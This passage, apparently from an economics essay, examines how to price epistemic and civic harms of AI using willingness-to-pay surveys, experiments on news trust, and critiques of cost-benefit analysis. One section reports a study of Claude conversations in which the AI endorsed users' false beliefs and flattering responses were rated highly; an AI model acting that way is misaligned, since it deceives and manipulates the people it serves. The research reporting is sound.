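Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues report in *Product market traps in social media* (2026) that fear of missing out was the most common reason people gave for using an app they wished they could switch off for everyone. None of these prices measures epistemic harm, because the students were valuing their social lives along with any true or false information they got from the apps. The experiment matters here because the same error can occur whenever a product hurts people who don't use it, as AI might.

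### Parents who buy what they would ban

AI homework tools are one example. Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 parents of teenagers in the United States, Canada and Britain for *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (2025). They asked how much each parent would pay for a $60, three-month subscription to a leading AI model for their child's education. As in the TikTok experiment, a random draw gave parents a reason to answer honestly. Each parent gave a separate price for each of four situations, in which 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in the area used AI.

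ECONtribute's *AI for homework* (2026) reports that parents would pay $1.83 more for AI homework help for every extra ten percentage points of teenagers using it. The amount they would pay rose by about $11, or more than 60%, between the lowest and highest shares of teenagers using it. About a fifth of parents reportedly gave fear of their child falling behind as the reason for their decision.

In the main experiment, some of the parents also read about a trial in which high-school students who had used AI without restrictions later scored nearly 20% lower on a test taken without it. Before reading about the trial, these parents expected AI to improve such skills. Afterwards, they expected it to damage them. The amount they would pay for the subscription hardly changed, but 57% said they would prefer a world where no students were allowed to use AI, compared with 44% of parents who had read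 only about its benefits.

The warning did not change what parents would pay for a subscription, so an economist who saw only those prices would conclude that it made no difference to them. The harm it described, a loss of the ability to reason unaided, is close to epistemic harm as defined here. The weakness of the experiment is that the question about a ban involved no money. It doesn't show how much parents would pay to keep AI out of every school, or whether they would still want a ban if one were about to happen.

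### What Americans would take to give up AI

The best-known estimates of AI's value to its users hold everyone else's behaviour fixed, as the first TikTok question did. They measure consumer surplus, the difference between what a product is worth to its users and what they pay for it. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked representative samples of American users whether they would give up all AI tools, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, for a month for a sum between $1 and $500. Nobody had to give anything up, so the study is a contingent valuation of a product people already use, and hypothetical bias could affect its results.

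In March 2026, the average user wanted $124.50 a month, which comes to $172 billion a year across 115 million users. Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the latest surplus, for July 2026, at $183 billion, up from $116 billion a year earlier. All of the growth since March has come from new users, because the average value per user fell slightly.

The total depends heavily on a minority of enthusiasts. In March, half of users would have given up AI for about $11 a month, less than a tenth of the average. The average also depends on the researchers' decision to cap each user's valuation at $500, although 12% of the people offered that amount turned it down. Extending their fitted curve to $1,000 would raise the average to about $200 and the yearly total to about $280 billion. With no cap, the average would be infinite because the curve falls so slowly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call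 the cap conservative, which is true if the enthusiasts would really refuse thousands of dollars. But even $500 may be too high if some of them were refusing a hypothetical offer on principle.

The larger problem is that the question leaves out some harms and benefits. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their welfare analysis is incomplete because it excludes effects on other people, and they mention addiction and the loss or gain of expertise among the effects they did not count. A user who gets a free summary of the news will value the summary but not the reporter's lost income. Someone who has picked up a false belief from a chatbot will value the answer as though it were true. The omitted effects could also be good, since other citizens benefit when a voter learns something accurate from a chatbot.

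Some of the $183 billion may also reflect people's wish not to fall behind others who use AI. A worker whose colleagues all use AI might want $200 to give it up for a month, yet prefer that nobody had it. Subtracting a separate estimate of the harm to non-users would not correct for this, because the users' own gain would still be too high. Researchers would have to ask the third TikTok question about AI to find out how much of the surplus comes from this wish.

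AI can also look more valuable because it has weakened the alternatives. *Braess's Paradox of Generative AI* presents a model in which AI draws people away from forums such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions. In some cases, this leaves every user worse off. The title refers to the finding that opening a new road can slow every driver's journey.

An invented example shows what this does to consumer surplus. Suppose a forum gives each user $10 of help a month, and a chatbot trained on its answers is at first worth $12. People switch, and the forum is soon worth only $1. Without new answers to learn from, the chatbot's value falls to $8. Each user would now want $7 a month to give up the chatbot, so a survey would find a surplus of $7, even though each user is $2 a month worse off than before the chatbot arrived. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's model of the news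 market raises the same possibility for journalism, because people may depend more on whatever information AI can still provide as the number of reporters falls.

### Why a newspaper can gain from fakes

How people act when reliable information seems scarcer might also show how much they value it. In *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, Campante, Durante and colleagues (2025) tested this with readers of *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a respected German newspaper. In February and March 2025, about 17,000 readers took one of two quizzes. Half tried to pick out AI-generated images from three pairs of pictures, and got only 28% right. The other half saw real photographs and answered easier questions about where they were taken.

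The AI quiz raised readers' concern about misinformation by 0.3 standard deviations and lowered their trust in news, including *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, by 0.1. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary.) Yet daily visits to the newspaper's website and app rose by 2.5% just after the quiz, and after five months subscriber retention was 1.1% higher, which meant about a third fewer cancellations.

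Campante had expected something like this, reasoning in beSpacific's *Trusted news sites may benefit in an internet full of AI-generated fakes* that if trustworthiness "becomes really scarce, then it becomes very valuable". When AI makes every source less reliable, a good newspaper loses less reliability than its rivals because it can check what it publishes, so its advantage grows even as readers trust it a little less.

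That is also why the extra demand is a poor measure of the total loss. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a newspaper is worth €30 a month to a reader and free sources are worth €22, so she will pay up to €8 for the newspaper. Fakes then lower the newspaper's value to €28 and the free sources' value to €12, so she will pay up to €16. If she subscribes both before and after at the same price, she loses €2 a month. Someone who can't afford a subscription loses €10. The €8 increase in what she would pay matches neither loss, and the newspaper's accounts would show only a gain.

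Nguyen points out that GDP has a similar fault, because spending on repairs and clean-up after pollution can raise it even though people are worse off. Subscriptions that people buy to avoid fakes would raise GDP in the same way.

Campante and colleagues estimate that the higher retention would bring the newspaper €456,000 a year, or about €1.60 for each of its roughly 285,000 online subscribers. The quiz made readers more aware of existing fakes without adding any to what they saw, so the revenue reflects a change in what they believed about the danger rather than the harm that AI fakes do to them. Nearly all the participants already subscribed, and people who don't pay for a newspaper might respond to the same quiz by giving up on news altogether.

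The rise in visits was statistically detectable only in the first days and had shrunk by more than half within three weeks, while the gap in cancellations grew over several months. The amount readers said they would pay for news did not change, so a survey alone would have missed the effect on their behaviour.

Outlets don't always gain from being honest. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, showed 2,870 British adults the same real article with either a news agency's photograph or a nearly identical AI image, then offered them the outlet's free newsletter. On average, the image made almost no difference to how many signed up. But 47% of those who saw the real photograph without a credit thought it was AI-generated, and people who believed an image was AI-generated were about ten percentage points less likely to sign up, even when it was real.

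People who are suspicious of an outlet may be quicker to call its pictures fake, so believing the pictures were fake may not have caused the whole difference. If it caused part of the difference, fakes made by others drive readers away from an honest publisher. Demand for reliable news could then fall as the harm grew, because readers no longer knew where to find it. An analyst who saw demand rise in Munich and fall in Britain could not tell from the direction alone which public had been harmed more.

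### Paying for fact-checks

The most direct behavioural evidence would come from people buying protection against falsehood. Assenza, Cardaci and Huber (2024), in *Fake News*, came close to providing such evidence with an experiment on 2,413 Americans in 2021. Participants judged whether 20 news headlines were accurate. Half of the headlines were false, so guessing would score 10 on average. Participants averaged 12.45, although 83% had rated their ability to spot false news as good or very good.

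Halfway through the task, the researchers told a random half of the participants how many of the first ten headlines they had judged correctly. Before and after the task, everyone divided $1,000 between consumer goods, health insurance and "misinformation insurance". The researchers described this insurance as a service, such as fact-checking, that protects against harm from inaccurate news. People who learned they had done worse than they thought allocated more to misinformation insurance.

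The $1,000 was imaginary, and the only real money was a donation to charity that depended on the headline scores of two randomly chosen participants. The result is therefore no stronger evidence of what people would pay than the Korean survey, and the product is harder to picture. But the researchers assigned the feedback at random, so its effect still shows that people's willingness to pay for fact-checks depends on knowing they need them.

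Real purchases have this problem as much as hypothetical ones. People buy air filters when they can smell smoke, but people who don't know they've been deceived have no reason to buy protection. If fakes become so good that nobody notices them, spending on fact-checks could fall to zero just as epistemic harm peaks. The German quiz and the American feedback both raised demand by correcting people's confidence, which suggests that ordinary spending understates what people would pay if they knew how often they were wrong.

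People may also not want accuracy for its own sake. In an experiment published in 2022, Felix Chopra, Ingar Haaland and Christopher Roth offered American Democrats a newsletter of political stories and told some of them that it would be fact-checked. When the stories came from an outlet on their own side, fact-checking made the newsletter seem more accurate but barely changed overall demand. It raised demand among moderates and lowered it among people with strong views. An economist who inferred the value of accuracy from those choices would get a negative number for committed partisans. That number may describe their tastes correctly, but it leaves out how their votes affect everyone else.

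### Inferring a price from life satisfaction

Another approach needs neither purchases nor questions about payment. Researchers ask people how satisfied they are with their lives, from 0 to 10, and compare the answers with their income and with how far they trust others. The simplest version assumes that

S = a + b ln Y + cT,

where S is life satisfaction, Y is income, T is trust, and a, b and c are numbers estimated from the data. The rise in income that would do as much for satisfaction as a rise in trust of ΔT is Y × (e^(cΔT/b) − 1).

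In a 2010 paper, John Helliwell and Haifang Huang applied this method to two Canadian surveys. They found that an increase of about a tenth of the scale in workers' trust in management was associated with as much extra life satisfaction as an income increase of more than 30%.

These values are so large partly because extra income is only weakly linked to satisfaction. Suppose doubling someone's income adds 0.2 points to their satisfaction and living among people they trust adds 0.4. Trust is then worth two doublings, or an increase of three times their income. If doubling income really adds 0.4 points, trust is worth only one doubling. Cheerful people may also trust others more readily, in which case part of the apparent value of trust is the value of being cheerful.

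The method is attractive for valuing civic harm because people don't have to know what has hurt them. A resident who has become lonelier and more suspicious will report a lower life-satisfaction score whether or not she blames fake recordings. But any one cause is likely to have a tiny effect. In 2021 guidance, the British Treasury valued one point of life satisfaction for one person for one year at £13,000. At that value, a fall of 0.01 points among 50 million adults would cost £6.5 billion a year. To have a good chance of detecting such a fall, researchers would need to compare two groups of around 630,000 people each.

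A valuation based on satisfaction can count epistemic harm as a benefit. Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Americans to leave Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. They became somewhat happier and less politically polarised, but also knew less about the news. A satisfaction measure would record a gain and give no weight to the lost knowledge. It would also rank a chatbot that flatters its users above one that corrects them, as long as the flattery kept them content.

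### The cost of putting it back

When people cannot agree on what a damaged thing was worth, an analyst can estimate the cost of restoring it instead. Courts and governments often do this with oil spills, because the cost of replanting a marsh is easier to estimate than how much people value it.

Local reporting is the most obvious civic good to value by what it would cost to replace. According to the Pew Research Center, American newspapers employed about 71,000 newsroom staff in 2008 and 31,000 in 2020. If each journalist costs $100,000 a year, including an editor's time and legal advice, replacing the 40,000 lost staff would cost $4 billion a year, or about $30 per household. AI did not cause those losses, which came before ChatGPT, so an analyst could attribute to AI only the cost of replacing jobs that disappear because of it.

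The calculation is easy to check, but it measures only the cost of replacing the newspapers, not the benefit of having them. The $4 billion figure is too high if few people would read the restored papers, and could be far too low if the papers had been keeping a hundred city governments honest. An analyst who values reporters at the cost of hiring them will always find that they are worth exactly what they cost. Economists therefore accept replacement cost as a stand-in for value only when the replacement does the same job, no cheaper one exists, and people would be willing to pay for it if they had to.

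Financial markets provide one independent check on the value of local reporting. In 2020, Pengjie Gao, Chang Lee and Dermot Murphy reported that local governments' borrowing rates rise by 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points after a local newspaper closes. A city with $100 million of new debt would pay an extra $50,000 to $110,000 a year, enough to employ about one journalist. Investors apparently expect governments to be managed worse without press scrutiny. They are risking their own money and have no reason to flatter the press, but they care only about being repaid, so the extra interest doesn't include what residents lose when they vote without knowing what the council has done.

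Restoration cost is most useful for valuing lost services that money can replace, such as court reporting or an archive of public records, and least useful for valuing trust. A city can rehire its reporters within a year, but residents who have learned to doubt every recording may still doubt the ones those reporters publish.

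## Whether civic goods should be priced at all

Better surveys and data could reduce many of the errors in these estimates. Some critics would object even to a perfect estimate, because they think money is the wrong measure for decisions about public knowledge or democracy. Most of them were writing about the environment, long before generative AI, but their arguments apply even more clearly to civic goods.

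### Citizens and consumers

The philosopher Mark Sagoff's *At the Shrine of Our Lady of Fatima* (1981) describes a meeting in Lewiston, New York, where the government had buried radioactive waste from the wartime atomic bomb programme. A speaker suggested that if the residents knew the scientific facts and could decide in a free market, they would choose to live near the site. The residents were unimpressed and wanted to know what the dangers were and what justified exposing people to them. Offering them money would not have answered either question.

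Sagoff argues that people act as consumers to get what they want for themselves, and as citizens to get what they think is right for the community. He admits that he had a couple of tickets fixed, saving him $50, and then helped vote the corrupt judge out of office. An economist who inferred the value of honest courts from the fixed tickets would conclude that Sagoff preferred corrupt courts.

Sagoff also argues that a judgement about the public good can be right or wrong, so people should assess the reasons for it. No amount of money would make three the square root of six, and in his view the case for or against abortion doesn't depend on what each side would pay. Economists give one another reasons why policy should be efficient, rather than asking how much each would pay for it to be, and he thinks everyone else's views should also be judged on the reasons for them.

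Heinzerling and Ackerman (2002), in *Pricing the Priceless*, add two related objections. The economist Amartya Sen pointed out that it makes little sense to ask what one person would pay to clean up an oil spill, because the clean-up won't happen unless others pay too. The philosopher Henry Richardson objected that cost-benefit analysis fixes people's preferences before they have had a chance to hear new information, argue and compromise.

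A survey framed as a vote on a compulsory tax can answer Sen's objection, because respondents decide as voters about a joint project. They can also base their answers on what they think is right for the town. Keat (1994), in *Citizens, Consumers and the Environment*, disputes Sagoff's division of people into two roles. Keat argues that protecting nature and pursuing consumption are both values that a culture shares, and that people have to settle the conflict between these values as citizens.

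Budgets force such choices anyway. Sagoff accepts that money is limited and does not object to finding the cheapest way to reach a goal a legislature has chosen. But the legislature still has to choose the goal. If College Park wants quick verdicts on suspicious recordings, its council must decide whether one day is quick enough or one hour is worth the extra cost.

Part of the objection still holds. Someone who would pay $50 for a fact-checking office because she thinks a town owes its voters honest evidence doesn't necessarily expect to be $50 better off. A total that includes answers like hers measures support for the office. That is useful to a council setting a budget, but economists usually present the total as a gain in well-being. The objection applies fully to questions about what a government is allowed to do. If most residents would pay to silence a critic of the mayor, their willingness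 to pay gives the council no reason to do it.

### Whose money counts

Norton, another writer on environmental values, defends willingness to pay because it shows how strongly people want something, whereas a vote shows only which side they are on. But willingness to pay also depends on how much money people have. In the Korean survey on fact-checking, people with higher incomes were willing to pay more.

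Suppose 100 residents are deciding whether to open a fact-checking office. Sixty of them earn $40,000 a year and would each pay $20 to have it. The other 40 earn $80,000, regard the office as a censor and would each pay $40 to prevent it. The two groups may feel equally strongly, since every resident would give up the same share of their income.

One remedy is to multiply each person's amount by a distributional weight,

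w = (Y_R / Y)^e,

where Y is the person's income, Y_R is a reference income and e measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. The British Treasury has used 1.3 for e. With $40,000 as the reference income, the poorer residents have a weight of 1 and the richer ones a weight of about 0.41.

| Way of deciding | For the office | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote each | 60 | 40 | It opens |
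| Total willingness to pay | $1,200 | $1,600 | It doesn't open |
| Total weighted by income | $1,200 | $650 | It opens |

The weighted total favours the office for any e above about 0.4. But choosing e is partly an ethical judgement about how much a poor person's dollar should count, and economists have no special authority to make it. Governments often take a simpler approach with deaths and apply the same value of a statistical life to rich and poor. They could also use one average value for everyone when pricing civic goods.

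In *The Limits of Quantification*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2014) imagines that people in wheelchairs would pay $200 a year for independent access to public toilets. Their well-being might rise by far more than one would infer from that sum, and society might want to give them equal opportunities regardless of what they would pay. Sunstein, who led the White House's regulatory review office from 2009 to 2012, concludes that willingness to pay should not be decisive for such goals.

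Weights can mislead when the people who benefit also pay. If a poor household values the fact-checking office at $10 a year but pays $30 a year in tax for it, the office makes the household worse off, however large a weight the analyst applies to the $10. Weights are more useful when one group pays and another benefits. An analyst can meet most of the objection by publishing both weighted and unweighted totals and showing who gains and who pays.

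### Things that are not for sale

Heinzerling and Ackerman list democracy with love, family and religion among the ultimate values that "are not and cannot be priced". They argue that economists don't avoid the problem by pricing small risks instead of whole lives. If a life is beyond price, so is a one-in-a-million risk to it, because a millionth of an infinite value is still infinite. By the same reasoning, a small increase in the chance that Britain loses free elections cannot be worth £29 a year to each adult, or any other sum.

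American regulators have accepted part of this argument. The Biden administration's 2023 guidance on cost-benefit analysis, which the Trump administration revoked in 2025, treated willingness to pay as inappropriate for valuing human dignity, civil rights and liberties, or indigenous cultures. Silverman (2025), in *The Biden Administration's Initiative to Modernize Regulatory Review*, calls this inconsistent, because the same guidance put a price on the risk of death. Economists have used the cost of travelling to the polls to estimate what people would pay to vote, so a lack of methods can't explain the exception. Silverman would resolve the inconsistency by relying less on prices everywhere.

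Votes show why the price someone would accept can be a bad guide to value. Suppose a town has 10,000 voters, and each would sell a vote for $50 because a single vote almost never changes the result. A buyer could take control of the town by buying a majority of the votes for about $250,000, although losing honest government might cost residents many times that. Economists can explain a ban on selling votes as a response to an externality, since each sale harms everyone else. The objection from rights goes further and holds that nobody may buy control of the town, even if the buyer could compensate every resident in full.

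Sunstein accepts that dignity, health and money are different kinds of good, and that a price doesn't capture what is valuable about each. He still thinks governments need prices, because officials will spend some particular amount on protecting each good whether or not they discuss the trade-off openly. Treating a good as infinitely valuable doesn't help them choose that amount. If one measure would cut the risk of a stolen election ten times as much as another, both would still have infinite benefits, and the analyst couldn't say which is better.

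Officials can also describe a harm without pricing it. In 2010 the US Department of Justice found that the priced costs of a rule requiring accessible single-user toilets exceeded the priced benefits by $2.20 to $5.00 per use. Silverman reports that the department also named a benefit it had left out of the calculation, the protection of users' dignity. In 2014 the Department of Transportation required rear-view cameras in new cars, although it put the costs at $546 million to $620 million and the priced benefits at no more than $396 million in its main estimates. Its reasons included the anguish of parents who run over their own children.

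Pricing everything can produce numbers that are worse than a description. When the Environmental Protection Agency needed a value for nonfatal bladder cancer in its analysis of arsenic in drinking water, it used one for chronic bronchitis because it had nothing better. An analyst who borrowed the value of a free press to price the effect of fake recordings would make a similar substitution. But officials may treat an unpriced harm as zero, which is one reason for the break-even analysis described in the next section.

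The objection to pricing therefore holds for rights themselves. A government can't justify taking away one group's votes by showing that everyone else would gain more than the group lost. But a government also has to decide how well to protect a right with limited money, such as how many polling stations to open or how much to spend on checking recordings. An approximate value can help with those decisions even if the right itself has no price.

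### When the harm changes the person who values it

Willingness to pay is meant to measure a loss from the victim's point of view, but the loss may change how much the victim values what was lost. Suppose each of 100 residents would pay $60 a year to keep the ability to trust recordings of local officials. Fakes then spread for five years, and researchers ask the residents what they would pay to get that ability back.

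| Residents after five years | Number | Would have paid before | Would pay now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe the fakes and think nothing is wrong | 40 | $60 | $0 |
| Have got used to doubting everything | 40 | $60 | $20 |
| Still feel the whole loss | 20 | $60 | $60 |
| Average | 100 | $60 | $20 |

A measure that would undo the damage for $30 per resident is worth buying if the council uses the values people held before the harm, but not if it uses the values they hold now. If the council waits long enough, it could have no reason left to act.

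The first two groups report less than $60 for different reasons. Members of the first group don't know about the damage, and would still pay $60 to escape it if they did. The second group knows that recordings have become unreliable but no longer minds as much. If these residents have truly adapted, $20 may accurately measure how much better off they would feel, but it leaves out whatever their town has lost because its voters have stopped looking for evidence.

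Evidence from real conversations suggests that the first problem occurs with AI. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Two of the four researchers work for Anthropic. Fewer than one conversation in 1,000 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality. But in a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average.

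Sharma and colleagues also found a small number of people who had acted on false beliefs that the AI had endorsed, for instance by ending a relationship or confronting supposed conspirators. Most still held those beliefs. Some people who had sent personal messages written by the AI soon regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me". A survey could ask the people with regrets to put a money value on their loss, but the believers would report no loss and might even pay to keep the AI. The researchers saw only single conversations, so some of the believers may have changed their minds later.

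Epistemic harm damages the judgement people need to answer a survey about how much they would pay to prevent it. Pollution seldom does this. People in a smoky town may stop noticing the smell and offer less for clean air, but death records will still show the damage, and the analyst can value those deaths using evidence from people elsewhere. Lead is a partial exception because it damages children's brains, though an IQ test can detect the loss whatever the child thinks.

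Sunstein (1993), in *Endogenous Preferences, Environmental Law*, mentions a poll taken after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in which the people living closest to the plant thought the risks were lowest. They may have been better informed, or they may have found the danger too distressing to admit. Sunstein compares such people to the fox in the fable who decides that grapes he can't reach are sour. The fact that the fox doesn't want the grapes doesn't justify keeping them from him.

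Harm that people do notice can have the opposite effect, as when the quiz on AI images made German readers more loyal to their newspaper.

Researchers can correct much of the first group's error by telling a panel what has happened, showing how often people mistake fakes for genuine recordings, and then asking for a value. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, argue that ordinary surveys are too demanding because respondents often have no value in mind and must construct one when asked. Deliberative valuation gives them time to construct one by discussing the evidence together. Sagoff (1998), in *Aggregation and Deliberation in Valuing Environmental Public-Goods*, also looks to deliberation as an alternative to pricing. But someone has to choose the evidence, and people who distrust every official source may reject it. A small panel that has spent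 a weekend studying the subject no longer represents the public.

Information won't restore the values people held before they adapted. To measure those, researchers need a survey from before the damage, or at least from its early stages. The Korean survey predates ChatGPT, but it measured the value of warnings about fake news in disasters. No comparable baseline exists for trust in recordings. Von Weizsäcker argues that cost-benefit analysis is still justified when preferences change, provided they are adaptive, though a bias towards the status quo remains. In the example, that bias favours protecting trust before the fakes spread and tolerating its loss afterwards.

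Asking people how satisfied they are doesn't avoid the problem either. *Happiness, higher wants, and policy evaluation* (2026) points out that institutions can shape the aspirations by which people judge their lives. Judging a policy by the values people will hold once it has worked would count a successful propaganda campaign as justified.

*Endogenous preferences, environmental economics, and welfare* (2026) suggests using the numbers more modestly. When a policy is small, an analyst can often tell which of someone's conflicting preferences fits best with their other attitudes. A large change may alter those attitudes too, so the paper treats preferences as evidence that gives only a range for well-being, which other kinds of evidence can narrow. In the example, the analyst would report $20 to $60 and check separately whether residents can still tell genuine recordings from fakes. Early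 surveys or objective tests therefore make the objection manageable. If researchers have only a survey taken after years of damage, the objection still holds, and a low value is very weak evidence that little was lost.

### Who decides what counts as harm

Correcting people's answers because they have been misled requires someone to decide what is true. Whoever does so could then also decide which beliefs count as damage and how much public money to spend on changing them. A government with that power could classify criticism of itself as information pollution. Even a fair-minded agency would make mistakes, and would find it hard to admit them if its budget depended on how much falsehood it reported. Sunstein warned in 1993 that overriding people's preferences carries a risk of totalitarianism, partly because officials can be ignorant or biased too.

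Companies have a conflict of interest as well. In the Claude study, researchers at the company that sells Claude helped define "reality distortion", and an automated classifier applied the definition, sometimes wrongly. When the researchers looked for people who treated the AI as their master, for example, the classifier also picked out people who had told the AI to call them master. Sharma and colleagues published their instructions to the classifier, so outsiders can test those instructions on other chatbots, but outsiders can't check the private conversations behind the results.

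Analysts can avoid most disputes about truth by measuring how well people can find things out. For example, they can measure verifiability by the number of days it takes to establish where a recording came from. They can measure access to sources by figures such as the share of council meetings a reporter attends or the share of a chatbot's claims that link to a document readers can open.

A third measure is calibration, which is how well people's confidence matches their accuracy. Researchers could make 100 recordings, half of them fake, and ask people to judge each one and say how sure they are. If people are right 60% of the time when they say they are 90% sure, they are overconfident by 30 percentage points. If that gap had been 20 points a few years earlier, their calibration would have got worse. Researchers can measure this without taking a side on immigration or abortion, because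 they know which recordings they faked.

These measures still require someone to select the recordings and decide which documents count as sources. But people with opposing politics can inspect those choices and repeat the test, which is much harder to do with a verdict on a disputed belief.

These cautious measures leave out a lot of harm. They would miss most of the effect of the Facebook vaccine stories, because most of it came from reports that fact-checkers had not flagged and that readers could easily trace to a newspaper. They would also miss a chatbot that encourages someone's suspicions about a spouse, since no outsider knows whether the suspicions are justified. The objection remains strong against any total that depends on an official list of false beliefs. It is much weaker against a value for faster verification or better access to sources, though that value covers only part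 of the epistemic harm.

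## How the numbers can enter cost-benefit analysis of AI risk

Governments and AI companies already decide how much to spend on preventing harm from AI. Most state the costs of prevention in money but describe the harm to public knowledge or democracy in words.

### What official assessments price

Frontier Economics' *Evidence to Support the Analysis of Impacts for AI Governance* (2023), which the consultancy wrote for the British government, follows this pattern. It compared regulating AI through one central regulator, or through each industry's existing regulator, with adding no AI rules. It put a ten-year price on the loss of banned products, the cost of compliance, the effect of uncertainty on investment and the regulators' own spending. Bans had by far the largest effect on the AI market. Under a central regulator, they would remove about 3.2% of AI firms.

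The priced effects include trust, but only customers' trust in AI products, which leads them to buy more and share more data. That estimate rests mainly on assumptions, which the consultants based partly on conversations with 14 AI companies, a regulator and two experts. They described discrimination, social manipulation and online harm without putting a money value on them, because they could not estimate how much of each the rules would prevent.

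Frontier Economics counts a banned firm's lost sales as lost value, and calls this a lower bound because customers often value a product at more than its price. But it assumes that AI firms have a profit margin of 10%. The other 90% of sales pays for staff, computers and other resources, many of which could be useful elsewhere, so the true loss could be smaller than the lost sales.

The consultants illustrated the scale of regulation's benefits with an estimate that workplace discrimination costs Britain £127 billion. They assumed that AI causes 1% of this and that regulation would prevent a tenth of AI's share, which gives a benefit of roughly £100 million. For social manipulation, the only relevant estimate they knew of was CHEQ and Cavazos's flawed figure of $78 billion for the global cost of fake news. The same two guesses would give a benefit of $78 million a year. If AI's share were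 25%, close to its share of the misinformation that Full Fact checks, the benefit would be almost $2 billion.

In its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, the European Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000. It described the protection of people's safety and rights but did not put a money value on it.

In 2024, California's privacy agency assessed a package of draft rules that covered automated decisions and also required some companies to audit their cybersecurity. The large benefit it valued in money was a fall in cybercrime. The agency expected the savings to grow from $1.5 billion in the first year to about $66 billion in 2036, against first-year costs of about $3.5 billion. It discussed fairness and people's control over automated decisions without giving them a money value. The totals make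 the package look worthwhile, but they don't show whether the rules on automated decisions would have passed a cost-benefit test on their own.

### How regulators and companies rate manipulation

Other rules require companies to assess harms but not to price them. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess every year how they affect civic discourse and elections, taking account of severity and probability. Platforms commonly grade these risks, for example as "low" or "high", before and after accounting for their own safeguards.

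The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that companies signing its safety chapter must always assess. The other three are cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Companies can express their risk estimates as numbers, scores or descriptions, and they set levels of acceptable risk mainly by what a model can do.

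Grades such as "high" and "medium" help a company decide which of its risks to deal with first, but they can't show whether a safeguard is worth £10 million. They don't measure how much a risk has fallen, and one company's "medium" may be another's "high".

AI companies' safety frameworks mostly concern catastrophes. OpenAI stopped treating persuasion as a tracked category in April 2025 and said it would address persuasion through usage rules and investigations of misuse. Its revised framework defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. It also limited the tracked categories to harms that would be sudden or impossible to remedy. A loss of $20 a year for each of a billion people would total $20 billion a year, well below the threshold for severe harm. Even a much larger loss of trust could be excluded if it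 were slow and could be remedied.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation, a danger OpenAI had stopped tracking, to its safety framework. A model reaches the threshold if it could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as the likely result. The framework still puts no monetary value on harm below that threshold.

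### What American regulators may leave unpriced

American agencies follow Circular A-4 when they weigh the costs and benefits of a rule. President Trump's January 2025 order, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (White House, 2025), directs officials to revoke the 2023 version and reinstate the 2003 one. It also requires agencies to offset the cost of each new regulation by removing costs from at least ten old ones. The required offset depends only on costs, so even a perfect estimate of the civic harm a rule would prevent wouldn't reduce it.

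In October 2025, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews regulations, added advice for agencies that want to repeal rules. OIRA's *Streamlining the Review of Deregulatory Actions* tells them to quantify gains in private freedom where they can and describe the rest in words. It gives pesticide disposal as an example of something to quantify, because analysts can calculate both the cost of disposal and the harm avoided. A rule about the American flag on wine labels, which affects only dignity, would suit an analysis entirely in words.

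Stuart Shapiro, a former OIRA analyst, objects in The Regulatory Review's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2025) that the memo formally allows officials to ignore cost-benefit analysis when it conflicts with the president's wishes. The memo is more guarded, since it warns agencies not to rely on words alone when they could quantify. But it is lopsided, because an agency repealing a rule on labelling AI images could give weight to companies' unpriced freedom, while the memo does not similarly encourage agencies to count unpriced harm to voters. The principle of considering unpriced effects is neutral, because Circular A-4 lets agencies do this whether they are making or repealing a rule.

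### A price for the risk of extinction

AI's most extreme risk is in one way easier to price than its effect on trust. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the $10 million or so at which American policymakers value a statistical life. If AI gives each person a 1% chance of dying, avoiding that risk is worth

$10 million × 0.01 = $100,000 per person,

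which is more than a year of national income per head. Spread over 20 years, it comes to $5,000 a year, or between 5% and 6% of income per head. Jones concludes that spending 5% of GDP a year could be justified, depending on how well the spending works. In most versions of a fuller economic model, at least 1% is justified even if future generations count for nothing.

How much the spending is worth depends heavily on how effective it is. If it lowered the risk only from 1% to 0.9%, it would be worth $10,000 per person, or about 0.6% of income a year, instead of $100,000.

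Jones compares this with the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with a roughly 0.3% risk of death. By the same multiplication, avoiding that risk was worth $30,000 per person, several times what the country gave up. Such large sums call for caution, partly because the value of a statistical life comes from people's choices about tiny risks. Someone who would pay $100 to avoid a risk of 1 in 100,000 may not be able to pay a thousand times as much to avoid a risk of 1 in 100.

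Still, the calculation has a sound basis. A death caused by AI is the same kind of loss as a death caused by a car or by soot, so analysts can use an existing price. They infer that price from people's ordinary choices, such as whether to take a dangerous job for higher pay. The main thing missing is the probability of such deaths, for which Jones relies on expert opinion.

An analyst who tried the same with trust would have neither a price nor a probability. Nobody buys small amounts of public trust, and no government has an official value for a unit of it. Even "a 1% risk to trust" is unclear. It could mean that everyone is certain to lose 1% of their trust or that there is a 1% chance of losing all of it, and people have no reason to value the two equally.

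### Deciding with a range

An analyst who can't defend a single figure can report a range. Suppose the benefit of a measure against AI fakes is between £20 million and £1 billion a year. The measure is worth having if it costs £5 million a year but not if it costs £2 billion a year, so the uncertainty doesn't change the decision in either case.

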